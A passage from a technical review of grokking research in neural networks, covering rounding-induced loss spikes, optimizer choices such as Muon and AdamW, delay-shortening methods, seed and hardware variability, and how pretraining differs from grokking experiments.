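| Loss and number format | Test accuracy, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Final margin, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Test accuracy, ε = 10⁻¹⁶ | Final margin, ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, bfloat16 | 93.3% | 5.1 | 94.2% | 5.8 |
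| Standard, 32-bit | 94.3% | 13.0 | 96.5% | 12.7 |
| Standard, 64-bit | 100.0% | 17.9 | 97.2% | 30.1 |
| Corrected, 32-bit | 100.0% | 17.9 | 99.0% | 36.8 |
| StableMax, 32-bit | 97.3% | 3,200 | 97.3% | 6,313 |
| Standard with gradients adjusted to add up to zero, 32-bit | 97.9% | 17.0 | 49.3% | 18.9 |

The corrected loss gave almost the same results in all three formats, and the margins closely matched the predicted limits of 18.4 at the default ε and 36.8 at ε = 10⁻¹⁶. Standard 64-bit arithmetic avoids the rounding problem at the default ε. At ε = 10⁻¹⁶, however, the predicted limit is just above the 64-bit threshold of 36.7, and some of the networks reached that threshold.

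The last row of the table shows that removing the spikes does not fully restore the learning signal. Liu, Cao and colleagues' adjustment removes the spikes by making the gradients add up to zero again. But after a collapse, the correct answer gets only 1/K of its true gradient, which is 1/31 on this task. Training is then stable, but at very small ε the network gets only about half of the test equations right.

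### Do slingshots help?

The strongest evidence that slingshots help generalization comes from modular division without weight decay. In Liu, Cao and colleagues' run, test accuracy jumped at each loss spike and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. They suggest that each spike moves the network to a different region of the loss landscape, where it can resume learning and may find a solution that generalizes better. Thilak and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern on CIFAR-10, where test accuracy usually peaked after the slingshots began.

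Barron and colleagues found the opposite in a two-layer network that learned a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. The standard and corrected losses gave nearly the same results until the margin reached the 32-bit threshold around step 1,250, when test accuracy was 61%. A spike then cut test accuracy to 23% under the standard loss, while accuracy kept rising to 85% under the corrected loss. On a³ + b, a spike lowered test accuracy from 60% to 21%. These runs set Adam's ε to 10⁻¹⁶, far below the default. A smaller ε allows Adam to take larger steps when gradients return, which may have made the spikes more destructive.

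With weight decay, spikes did less damage but still slowed grokking. In the experiment on addition modulo 31, networks with the corrected loss grokked faster on all five seeds. The difference in final accuracy, 94% with the standard loss against 100% with the corrected loss, is weaker evidence because the standard-loss runs varied by about five percentage points between seeds.

Barron and colleagues reconcile these results by looking at what controls the weight norm. The networks that seemed to benefit from slingshots had no weight decay but had LayerNorm before the output layer. LayerNorm rescales the features to a standard size, so enlarging the weights before it doesn't change the logits. Larger weights do make each training step less effective, because a step of a given length turns a long weight vector less than a short one. Every spike lengthens the vector, which acts like an accidental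 cut in the learning rate and can help late in training.

If weight decay already controls the norm, the spikes lose this benefit and only disrupt training. With neither weight decay nor LayerNorm, nothing keeps the logits stable when a spike changes the weights, so a single spike can destroy much of what the network has learned.

This explanation fits the reported results, but the experiments also differ in task, architecture and ε. A direct test would add LayerNorm to one of the networks that a spike damaged and change nothing else. Liu, Cao and colleagues varied LayerNorm in their own networks and found that it makes slingshots start earlier, but they were studying when spikes occur, not whether spikes improve test accuracy.

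The two groups also make different comparisons. One finds that test accuracy is higher after each spike than before it. If Softmax Collapse had stopped the network from learning, almost anything that restored its gradients could raise test accuracy. Barron and colleagues compare the standard loss with a correctly computed one, under which the gradients never vanish. A slingshot can therefore restart learning in a run that a rounding error has stalled, yet the run may still do worse than one without the error.

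## Learning rate, choice of optimizer and methods that shorten the delay

The optimizer and its learning rate affect how much data and time a network needs to generalize. Power and colleagues compared nine training set-ups on S₅, the task of combining two reorderings of five objects, and gave each 100,000 steps. Seven used Adam without weight decay and varied the batch size, the learning rate, dropout or random noise in the updates or weights. The other two used AdamW with weight decay λ = 1. All nine fitted the training equations within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, so they differed mainly in how well they generalized.

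The networks generalized only if the learning rate lay within a window of about one order of magnitude. Noise from small batches or from random numbers added to the weights helped. Weight decay helped most and more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other changes. It worked almost as well when it pulled the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero, so Power and colleagues think that a preference for small weights explains only part of its benefit. The comparison somewhat favours AdamW, because they had already tuned their default settings, which included AdamW with λ = 1, on S₅ and modular addition.

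Researchers have since proposed several methods to shorten the delay and reported speed-ups of about 1.2 to 50 times. These figures depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned the baseline, the ordinary training run used for comparison.

### Naive loss minimization

After memorization, the weight updates largely scale up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any answers. Prieto and colleagues call this naive loss minimization. A change d to the weights is naive if it lowers the training loss and multiplies all the logits by the same constant:

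f(θ + d, x) = c · f(θ, x), with c > 1, for every input x

Lengthening the weight vector has exactly this effect in networks whose output scales with a power of the weights. In the output layer, the cosine similarity between the updates and the naive direction reached 0.9, where 1 means the same direction, so most of each update to that layer did not help generalization.

Their remedy, ⊥Grad ("ortho-grad"), removes the part of the gradient g that is parallel to the weights:

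g⊥ = g − (θ · g / θ · θ) θ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η g⊥

For a network with only two weights, θ = (3, 4), and a gradient of (−2, −1), the fraction is −10/25 = −0.4. Subtracting −0.4 × (3, 4) from the gradient leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to θ. Prieto and colleagues proved that a small enough step against this remaining gradient still lowers the training loss.

⊥Grad takes each step at right angles to the weight vector, so the weight norm can only grow. Even so, simple gradient descent with ⊥Grad brought a transformer to 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without weight decay or a delay between memorization and generalization.

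Prieto and colleagues also compared ⊥Grad with AdamW at several weight decays, using a simpler network on modular addition. Stronger decay shortened the delay until, at λ = 8, the network no longer generalized fully. ⊥Grad was faster than AdamW at its best weight decay, and its training and test accuracy reached 100% almost together, while the networks with weight decay still memorized first. Testing several weight decays makes the comparison fairer than using a single default, but varying λ alone doesn't show how AdamW would perform with a better learning rate.

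⊥Grad helped little outside the usual grokking tasks. It raised the test accuracy of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 images from 60.0% to 62.7%, but the difference on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was less than half a percentage point. GPT-2 small, trained for one pass over WikiText-103, did slightly worse with ⊥Grad. The correct word was among its top five guesses 59.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for AdamW. A model that sees each text once presumably never gets every training answer right, so ⊥Grad has little naive loss minimization to remove.

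Naive loss minimization also helps explain why simple gradient descent rarely groks under cross-entropy. As the logits grow, the gradients shrink, and eventually updates become too small to change the weights in 32-bit arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues found that such lost updates became much more common during training on modular addition. Adam mostly avoids the problem because it enlarges small gradients.

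### Amplifying slow gradients

*Grokfast* starts from the idea that fast-changing parts of the gradient lead to memorization and slow-changing parts to generalization. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, therefore add an average of the last w gradients to the current one before the optimizer uses it:

ĝₜ = gₜ + a · average(gₜ₋w₊₁, …, gₜ)

Changes that cancel out over w steps hardly affect the average, while a weak but steady push is amplified by a factor of up to 1 + a. Lee and colleagues tested this on multiplication modulo 97 with a two-layer transformer, using w = 100 and a = 5:

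| Set-up | Steps to 95% validation accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no weight decay | 39,890 | – |
| Filter from the start | 2,940 | 13.6 |
| Filter from step 500, after memorization | 1,920 | 20.8 |
| Filter from the start, λ = 0.01 | about 790 | 50.5 |

Switching the filter on only after memorization still sped up generalization, so the method shortens the delay itself. However, a network trained on the averaged gradients alone did not converge, so the fast-changing parts of the gradients are not entirely harmful.

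The paper's main result, a 50-fold speed-up, compares a run with both the filter and weight decay to a run with neither. Training with the same weight decay but no filter became unstable, so the experiment doesn't give a speed-up at equal weight decay. Lee and colleagues also searched 28 combinations of the filter's parameters a and w. Each step in the run with the filter took 2.4 times as long, so the speed-up in computing time was 20.5-fold.

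Storing 100 past gradients is impractical for large models. A second version keeps a single running average, which needs only as much extra memory as one copy of the weights. Lee and colleagues used it to speed up grokking on MNIST, IMDb reviews and QM9 molecules. On MNIST, the delay shrank by a factor of 22 and the final accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. These experiments copied set-ups from *Omnigrok*, in which Liu and colleagues had deliberately created a delay, so they show that the filter can shorten the delay on other kinds of data, but not that it improves ordinary training on them.

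### Learning how to change the gradient

NeuralGrok replaces the fixed filter with a small second network that learns which parts of the gradient to strengthen. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralGrok*, set aside 2% of the training examples for this purpose. The second network gives every entry of the gradient a positive weight p, and the weights sum to 1. The main network then trains on

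g′ = c · (p · g) / ‖p · g‖

where p · g multiplies the two lists entry by entry and c sets the length of the result. Every few steps, a copy of the main network takes a trial step with the changed gradient. The second network is then adjusted to lower the copy's loss on the examples that were set aside, so it learns to favour updates that help on examples outside the current batch.

Zhou and colleagues compared NeuralGrok with ordinary training and both versions of Grokfast. The table gives the number of steps to 95% test accuracy:

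| Task | Ordinary training | Grokfast, average of past gradients | Grokfast, running average | NeuralGrok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b mod 97 | 1,650 | 1,780 | 1,820 | 900 |
| a − b mod 97 | 4,330 | 2,990 | 1,340 | 1,467 |
| a × b mod 97 | 1,280 | 1,150 | 1,400 | 918 |
| a² − b mod 97 | 4,820 | 3,830 | 2,730 | 1,845 |
| ac + bd − e mod 7 | not within 1,000,000 | 8,853 | not learned | 1,896 |

The third row is a second test of Grokfast on the task where it had produced its largest speed-ups. In this test, Grokfast was only about 1.1 times as fast as ordinary training, mainly because ordinary training needed 1,280 steps, compared with 39,890 in the original test. Zhou and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.001, whereas Lee and colleagues used none, and other details may differ. Evidently, most of the original delay on this task came from settings that ordinary tuning can improve.

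NeuralGrok's baseline is also sensitive to λ. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues report that ordinary training at λ = 0.01 failed even to memorize the training equations, so they used 0.001. NeuralGrok's advantage over ordinary training was a factor of 1.4 to 3 on the four simpler tasks at this smaller value, but would have looked unlimited at the larger one. Two values are also a narrow search, given that Power and colleagues trained a similar transformer successfully with AdamW at λ = 1.

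The failure may have occurred because the code used an L2 penalty instead of true weight decay. Under Adam, even a weak penalty can push the weights towards zero in full-sized steps when the other gradients are small.

Part of NeuralGrok's gain comes simply from rescaling its gradients. When Zhou and colleagues rescaled every gradient to length 1 in otherwise ordinary training, the network learned the five-number task in the last row, on which ordinary training had failed. The right baseline for the learned weights p is therefore ordinary training with rescaling. The step counts also leave out the computation needed to train the second network.

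All the tests used modular arithmetic, and what the second network learned on one task carried over poorly to others. After training on the five-number task, it still showed a clear delay on subtraction.

### Starting from a weaker model's embeddings

Another approach gives the network better starting features. The method in *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) first trains a smaller, weaker model on the same examples, then reuses its embeddings in the larger target model. Since the target's embedding vectors are longer, its embedding table is the product of two matrices:

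E = A · B

Matrix A has one row per symbol and starts from the weak model's embeddings, and matrix B expands each row to the length the target model needs. According to *Let Me Grok for You*, the target model then generalizes without delay, even if the weak model generalized only partly.

This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation that modular arithmetic groks because the network starts with random vectors and has to find an orderly arrangement. It also fits Song and Ye's finding that smaller transformers can generalize without a delay where larger ones grok. However, some of the learning has only moved to the weak model, so a fair measure of the speed-up has to include the training of both models.

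### Muon and AdamW

Muon is an optimizer for weight matrices that engineers also use to train large language models. It adds up a matrix's recent gradients and makes the singular values of the sum roughly equal. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions, so Muon's update has about the same strength in every main direction, including those that are weak in the gradient. AdamW instead rescales the update to each weight separately. When Muon is used, AdamW usually still trains the embeddings and the output layer.

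Computing singular values exactly is slow, so Muon approximates the result. It divides B by its length to get X, then repeats a step called a Newton–Schulz iteration, usually five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

This changes each singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Over five repetitions, a value of 0.01 becomes about 0.03, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and 0.70. Larger values also end up near 1.

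In *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025) compared Muon with AdamW on modular arithmetic, greatest common divisors and parity. Averaged over all tasks and three versions of softmax, the networks grokked after 103 epochs with Muon and 153 with AdamW, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. They used equivalent weight decay for both optimizers, but describe AdamW's other settings only as typical and report no tuning. Using equal weight decay may also be unfair, because the best value can differ greatly between optimizers.

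Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, tested which part of Muon speeds up grokking. On addition modulo 97, networks first reached 95% validation accuracy after 1,856 steps with full Muon and 2,372 with AdamW. Muon took 1,744 steps without its scale factor for matrix shape, and 3,088 with the scale factor but without equalizing the singular values. Its advantage over AdamW therefore comes from equalizing the singular values.

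Wang also varied the learning rate and measured both when a network first reached 95% and when it reached 95% for good, meaning until the end of training:

| Learning rate | AdamW, first | Muon, first | AdamW, for good | Muon, for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 6,750 (3 of 4 seeds) | 5,481 | 7,633 | 5,481 |
| 0.001 | 2,381 | 1,856 | 6,044 | 4,744 |
| 0.003 | 838 | 881 | 7,769 | 6,631 |

Raising AdamW's learning rate tenfold made it first reach 95% accuracy eight times sooner, a much larger effect than switching to Muon. But AdamW needed slightly more steps at the highest rate than at the lowest to reach 95% and stay there. Which setting is faster can also depend on the measure. With one Newton–Schulz iteration instead of five, networks first reached 95% after 1,395 steps instead of 1,750, but accuracy later collapsed on six of eight seeds, and networks took 3,800 steps on average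 to reach 95% and stay there.

On subtraction, though, Muon was slower than AdamW, needing 8,925 steps compared with 5,850. Wang attributes this to Muon's scale factor, but Muon was still slightly slower without it, at 6,230 steps.

### How the choice of baseline changes Muon's speed-up

Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, tuned both optimizers, with eleven combinations of learning rate and weight decay for AdamW and nine for Muon. They trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the equations for addition modulo 113. Their results give three different speed-ups:

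| Comparison | AdamW | Muon | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest setting, one seed | 6,300 | 5,400 | 1.17 |
| Selected setting, median of five seeds | 8,300 | 5,400 | 1.54 |
| Average of all settings that grokked | 30,486 | 13,011 | 2.34 |

The first row understates Muon's practical advantage because AdamW's fastest setting never held 95% accuracy on three of five seeds. For the second row, Janati and colleagues chose the fastest AdamW setting that stayed above 95% in the sweep. No Muon setting met that condition, so they chose Muon's fastest setting.

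The third row mostly reflects the choice of settings. The three AdamW settings with ηλ of 0.003 or 0.01 all grokked in under 9,000 steps, while the four that grokked with ηλ of 0.001 or less took more than 25,000. This roughly fits the inverse relationship between the delay and ηλ. Three of the four AdamW settings that never grokked had an ηλ no larger than the smallest that succeeded, and may have needed more than the 100,000 steps allowed.

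Both optimizers fitted the training equations within 200 to 800 steps in every run that grokked, so Muon shortens the delay and not just training as a whole, though the delay still lasted thousands of steps. Muon's advantage may be larger on harder versions of the task. With a training fraction of 20%, Muon grokked after 15,100 steps, while AdamW did not grok within 100,000. However, that comparison used the settings chosen at 30%, and AdamW might need different ones with less data.

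All nine Muon settings lost accuracy at some point after grokking, one of them falling to 0.78%, which is chance level. Four of the seven AdamW settings that grokked also collapsed. Cutting Muon's learning rate to a tenth after grokking did not prevent the collapse on any of five seeds, but correcting the rounding error in the cross-entropy did, at least until step 100,000, so the collapse in those networks was largely a numerical fault. However, when Janati and colleagues added a normalization layer and used the corrected loss from the start, all four runs still collapsed, this time because of updates to the embeddings.

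## Interactions between settings and variation across seeds

A weight decay that makes one network grok can stop another from learning at all. Even with identical settings, runs can differ widely between random seeds. An experiment that varies one setting and trains a few networks may therefore reveal little about other networks, or even about the same network trained with new seeds.

### Phase diagrams

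Liu and colleagues trained a small model to add two numbers, in which a decoder turns the sum of the numbers' vectors into an answer. They kept the learning rate of the vectors at 0.001 and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. Their phase diagram shows which of four outcomes each combination produced.

At high decoder learning rates, weak weight decay led to memorization without generalization, while strong weight decay prevented learning. Grokking occurred between the regions of fast generalization and memorization in all three diagrams, two for addition with different losses and one for composing permutations of three objects.

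Liu and colleagues attribute this to the relative learning speeds of the model's two parts, the vectors and the decoder. A fast decoder can fit the training examples while the vectors are still disordered, which leads to memorization. If the decoder is extremely slow, the network generalizes eventually, but slowly. The network generalizes quickly only if the vectors learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

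The effect of weight decay also differed between models. In a transformer that learned addition modulo 53, some weight decay in the decoder sped up generalization considerably, unlike in the small model. The researchers suspect that the transformer's much longer vectors explain the difference. Strong dropout cut the transformer's generalization time to under 1,000 steps and removed the delay.

The boundaries in these diagrams are less exact than they look. For addition, the test set held only ten equations, so a network had to answer all ten correctly to exceed the 90% cut-off. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) includes a diagram that uses the same seed and starting weights in every cell for a given dataset. This makes neighbouring cells easier to compare, but the diagram can't show whether another seed would move the boundary.

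Whether an operation groks doesn't always depend on the learning rate. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), four operations grokked at all six learning rates, and two others, which were more complex, grokked at none.

### The best weight decay for two networks

Manir and Rupa searched for the best weight decay separately for two networks that learned addition modulo 97 from 20% of the equations. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of plain, fully connected layers, with four layers and a learning rate of 0.03. They trained it using SGD with momentum, which adds up recent gradients. The other was a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001. Each weight decay had three seeds and up to 400,000 steps:

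| Network | λ | Runs that grokked | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – |
| MLP | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| MLP | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| MLP | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| MLP | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| MLP | 0.002 | 0 of 3 | – |
| MLP | 0.005 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Transformer | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Transformer | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 |
| Transformer | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 |
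| Transformer | 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
| Transformer | 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 |
| Transformer | 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

The MLP did best at λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.002, no run reached 99% training accuracy within 60,000 steps. Below the best value, the delay was roughly inversely proportional to λ. A tenfold increase from 0.0001 to 0.001 shortened it by a factor of 8.7.

The transformer's best value, λ = 5, is 5,000 times the MLP's, but the difference in how strongly the weights shrink is smaller. Each step removes a fraction ηλ of each weight, which is 0.00003 for the MLP and 0.005 for the transformer, a ratio of about 170. If the penalty passes through the momentum term, as it does in PyTorch's SGD, its long-run effect in the MLP is about ten times larger, reducing the ratio to roughly 17.

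It is also doubtful that λ = 5 is the transformer's best value. When Manir and Rupa ran five seeds at that setting, the mean delay was 50,800 steps instead of 24,000. Five seeds at λ = 1 also averaged 50,800. The differences in the transformer's delay at λ = 0.5 and above may therefore be mostly noise.

### Comparing architectures, activation functions and depths

The same experiments show how much a comparison between architectures depends on the settings. Manir and Rupa had first estimated that the transformer's delay was 2.18 times as long as the MLP's. They withdrew this estimate because the transformer's weight decay and learning rate had been poorly chosen. They then made two further comparisons, with five seeds for each network:

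| Weight decay used | Transformer's mean delay | MLP's mean delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for each network (1 and 0.0005) | 50,800 | 45,600 | 1.11 |
| Best for each network in the search (5 and 0.001) | 50,800 | 26,800 | 1.90 |

The paper calls the settings in the first comparison "matched", but the optimizer, learning rate and weight decay all differed between the networks. It treats the ratio of 1.90 as definitive and says the first ratio was so small because λ = 1 was a poor choice for the transformer. But a poor choice for the transformer would make the ratio larger. The transformer's mean delay was the same in both comparisons, so the entire increase came from better tuning of the MLP.

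The transformer's delays also varied so much between seeds that the difference of 24,000 steps in the second comparison is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The experiments therefore support a smaller gap than the original estimate, but they don't establish whether the transformer is slower.

Changing the settings even reversed which of two activation functions did better. An activation function is the non-linear function that each hidden unit applies to its input. Manir and Rupa compared ReLU with its smoother relative GELU in four-layer MLPs. With λ = 0.002, a learning rate of 0.01 and 256 units per layer, ReLU grokked on two of five seeds and GELU on none. With λ = 0.0005, a learning rate of 0.03 and 512 units per layer, both grokked on all five seeds, and GELU's mean delay was less than a quarter of ReLU's. Manir and Rupa attribute the reversal to weight decay, which fits the MLP's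 failure at λ = 0.002 in the table above, but the learning rate and width also changed.

This reversal also weakens Manir and Rupa's conclusion that deeper networks need stabilization such as residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. At the first combination of settings, GELU networks with two layers grokked on four of five seeds, those with four layers on none, and an eight-layer network with residual connections on three. But the plain four-layer network grokked on every seed at the second combination, so its earlier failure was at least partly due to the settings.

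### Different limits in different studies

Three other studies from 2026, all using AdamW, measured how often networks generalize at different weight decays, and their results differ on which values work. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) trained four-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, with 10 to 30 seeds for each setting. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) trained MLPs at 384 combinations of settings, with one seed each. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) trained a transformer with only 11,856 weights, using at least ten seeds for most settings.

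| Study | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | near 0% | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Kataria | not tested | under 60% | over 95% |
| Ootani | 27% | 90% | 0% |

Verma puts the boundary between memorization and grokking at λ = 0.016 for the standard transformer and at 0.051 for an MLP. Kataria conjectures a boundary near λ = 1, about 60 times Verma's value for the transformer. However, Kataria reports percentages of many different combinations of settings, while Verma reports percentages of seeds at one combination.

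At the upper end of the weight decay range, Verma's networks failed at λ = 10 and Ootani's at λ = 1. One possible reason is that AdamW keeps every weight below about 1/λ, and a very small network may need larger individual weights to produce the same outputs.

Ootani's study also defines "grok" slightly differently, counting every run whose test accuracy ever reaches 70%, with or without a delay. In the example runs at λ = 0.1, training accuracy was only briefly ahead of test accuracy, so many of them would count as prompt generalization in this report. The results show how settings affect whether this network generalizes, but little about how long the delay lasts.

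Kataria also estimated how the settings combine. Among the runs that grokked, doubling the training fraction cut the time to generalize by an average factor of 4.1, doubling weight decay by 1.6, and doubling the learning rate by 1.4. A statistical model with these separate effects explained 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time, and adding interactions between settings and the type of task raised this to 82%. Weight decay mattered less when the network had more training data. Kataria describes three other interactions as significant, but the paper's explanations contradict the signs of its coefficients.

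### Model size and the race to memorize

Song and Ye explain why larger transformers grok while smaller ones generalize without delay. Both can learn the rule, but larger networks memorize much faster. There is no delay if a network generalizes before it has had time to memorize.

To time memorization by itself, they trained each network on random answers. The time depended mainly on the capacity fraction f, which is the amount of information in the answers divided by the amount the network can store. They estimated that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per weight. Over the range they tested,

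memorization time ≈ 12.1 · exp(11.1 f) epochs

Doubling the size of a network halves f. If f falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the memorization time drops from about 1,030 epochs to 110. Doubling the size only about halves the generalization time. Above a certain size, memorization is therefore faster than generalization, and the network should begin to grok.

Song and Ye tested this on division with ten moduli between 97 and 139, using ten seeds for each network size. The predicted and observed sizes had almost the same order across the moduli, with a rank correlation of 0.99. But grokking consistently began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. The test is also not fully independent, because the generalization time and the grokking delay come from the same training runs.

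Delays near this threshold can be very short. Song and Ye call grokking consistent if every seed shows a delay of at least one epoch, which is only ten steps at modulus 97. At three of the network sizes they tested with that modulus, the shortest delay was two to five epochs, or 20 to 50 steps. Under Liu and colleagues' cut-off of 1,000 steps, such runs would count as prompt generalization.

Song and Ye then varied the other settings. In many cases they could not locate both the predicted and the observed size, often because some runs did not finish learning within the training budget:

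| Setting varied | Cases with both sizes located | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 19 of 42 | 0.81 |
| Learning rate | 6 of 25 | 1.00 |
| Training fraction | 14 of 25 | 0.98 |
| Initialization scale | 5 of 15 | 0.70 |
| Number of layers | 2 of 25 | – |

They conclude that the association holds for the first three settings and that the evidence is inconclusive for the last two. The exact prediction holds less well. Grokking typically began at a size 60% below the prediction at λ = 0.3 and 78% below it at λ = 0.01. The gap shrank from 55% at a training fraction of 30% to 9% at 70%. The formula must therefore be recalibrated for each set-up. For weight decay and learning rate, the predicted size did not detectably improve a forecast that already used the modulus and the setting itself.

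The map of where grokking occurs also depends on the number of seeds. When Song and Ye used the same five seeds everywhere instead of all ten, 76 of 1,736 combinations of modulus and network size changed class. A combination counts as consistent grokking only if every seed shows a delay, so one network size at modulus 197 didn't qualify because only eight of its ten seeds did.

### The same seed with a different processor

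Even a fixed seed does not always fix the outcome. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on how many threads (parallel streams of computation) the processor uses, and on the type of processor. Ootani changed only these two things while the network learned addition modulo 10 from 80 of the 100 possible equations:

| Change | λ | Successes before | Successes after | Seeds whose outcome changed |
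|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one thread to four | 0.01 | 74 of 300 | 81 of 300 | 49 |
| From CPU to GPU | 0.1 | 86 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 19 |

Changing the number of threads lowered the best test accuracy from 80% to zero with one seed and raised it from 25% to 100% with another. The overall success rate hardly changed. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −7 to +2 percentage points for threads and from −8 to +10 for processors, so a moderate shift is still possible. Softmax Collapse, by contrast, shifts outcomes only towards failure.

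If the new processor had made every outcome a fresh random draw at the same success rates, about 25 of the 100 outcomes would have changed. In fact 19 did, so the seed had little remaining influence on whether a run succeeded. The change in threads altered 49 of 300 outcomes, far fewer than the 115 expected from fresh random draws, so the seed still mattered considerably there.

Ootani withdrew three findings from earlier runs, including that changing the number of threads cut success from 95% to 55% and that using a GPU cut it from 95% to 45%. The comparison over many seeds did not confirm either effect.

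The third finding, that the network could not learn ab + cd modulo 10, came from too little training data rather than another accident of the seed, as Ootani describes it. The network failed on all ten seeds when trained on about 8% of the possible equations, but learned the task on all five seeds when trained on 40%. The amount of data needed also depended on the modulus. With 10% of the equations, the network learned the task modulo 7 on all three seeds, but modulo 10 on none of five.

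### How much a few runs can show

Because the outcome varies in these ways, the result of a grokking experiment is best stated as a success rate over many seeds, together with the settings and the number of training steps. With few seeds, such a rate is very uncertain. If a network groks with probability p, the chance that three runs out of three grok is p³. The lower limit of the exact 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which this chance is 2.5%:

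p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.29

Three successes in three runs are compatible with any true success rate from 29% to 100%. The Wilson interval, an approximation that Ootani uses, gives 44% to 100%. Ten successes in ten runs raise the exact lower limit to 69%, and raising it above 90% takes 36 successes in 36 runs.

Testing only a few seeds can also make a setting that sometimes works look as if it never does. In an early test, Ootani's network failed to learn (a + b)(c + d) modulo 10 from 20% of the equations on all three seeds. In a later test, it succeeded on three of ten seeds. If the true success rate is 30%, three seeds will all fail about a third of the time.

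Results at neighbouring settings can partly make up for a small number of seeds. In Manir and Rupa's search, the MLP grokked on all three seeds at λ = 0.001 and failed on all three at λ = 0.002, which is weak evidence by itself. But it also grokked on all three seeds at λ = 0.0005 and failed on all three at λ = 0.005. If λ made no difference, such a clean split of the twelve runs would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

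Average delays need similar care, because researchers often leave out runs that have not generalized by the end of training. Manir and Rupa's two-layer MLP had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps on four seeds, and had still not generalized after 400,000 steps on a fifth. They report a mean of 72,000 steps for the four runs that grokked. Including the fifth would raise the mean to at least 137,000 steps, but the median of all five is 32,000 regardless of when the fifth would have generalized.

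## How frontier training differs from grokking experiments

A typical grokking experiment trains a network on each example thousands of times, while a large language model trains on most of its text about once. The language model therefore rarely reaches the state in which grokking starts, with training loss near zero and test loss still high.

### Comparing the settings

Closed laboratories publish few of the settings for their frontier runs, so a detailed comparison has to rely on open models. Two small ones are well documented. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on web pages. Liu, Cao and colleagues, who traced slingshots to rounding errors, also trained a language model with 110 million weights. The table compares the settings in both studies with those Power and colleagues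 usually used for modular division. A token in the table is a word or part of a word.

| Setting | Modular division | 124-million-weight model | 110-million-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 100,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Data per step | 512 equations | 65,536 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
| Passes over the data | about 11,000 | at most one | not reported |
| Training loss at the end | near zero | above 3 | zero on about 3% of tokens |
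| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW | AdamW |
| Weight decay λ | 1 | 0, 0.1 or 0.3 | 0 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0006, falling to 0.00006 | falling to 0.00001 |

A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻³, or about 5%, for the correct next token. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because most sentences can continue in several ways. A training loss near zero on ordinary text would mean the model had memorized the text.

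The other settings differ less. Engineers also train language models with Muon, which shortened the delay on modular addition but did not remove it. Language models start from weights of standard size, whereas researchers had to enlarge the starting weights three to ten times to make networks grok on molecules, film reviews and images. Language-model training does most of its arithmetic in the 16-bit format bfloat16 but usually computes the loss in 32 bits, as most grokking experiments do.

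### The time scale of weight decay in one run

On its own, weight decay shrinks the weights to 37% of their size in 1/(ηλ) steps. For modular division that is 1,000 steps, so the run in the table lasts 100 such periods. For the 124-million-weight model with λ = 0.1, the period at the highest learning rate is

1/(ηλ) = 1/(0.0006 × 0.1) ≈ 16,700 steps

The 50,000-step run lasts about 1.65 periods, because the learning rate falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak and averages about 0.00033. If the learning rate stayed at its peak, the run would last three periods.

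That is still long enough for weight decay to matter. In the two studies by Truong and colleagues, transformers typically grokked 1.3 to 4.9 periods after the start of training. So the small number of periods in pretraining is not a good reason to expect no grokking.

The calculation does not predict grokking either, because the delay formula applies only once the gradient has almost vanished. In one-pass training, new text keeps producing gradients that push useful weights back up. The model also has no memorized solution to the whole training set that weight decay could slowly replace. It may memorize individual passages early on, but the formula does not account for later text changing the same weights.

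### What weight decay does in pretraining

D'Angelo and colleagues first compared many passes over the data with a single pass by training a ResNet18 on between 10,000 and 5 million images. They kept the number of training steps the same, so the number of passes ranged from 500 down to one. With many passes, weight decay lowered the test error, although the network still fitted its training images perfectly. With a single pass, training and test error were about the same, and weight decay only made training slightly faster.

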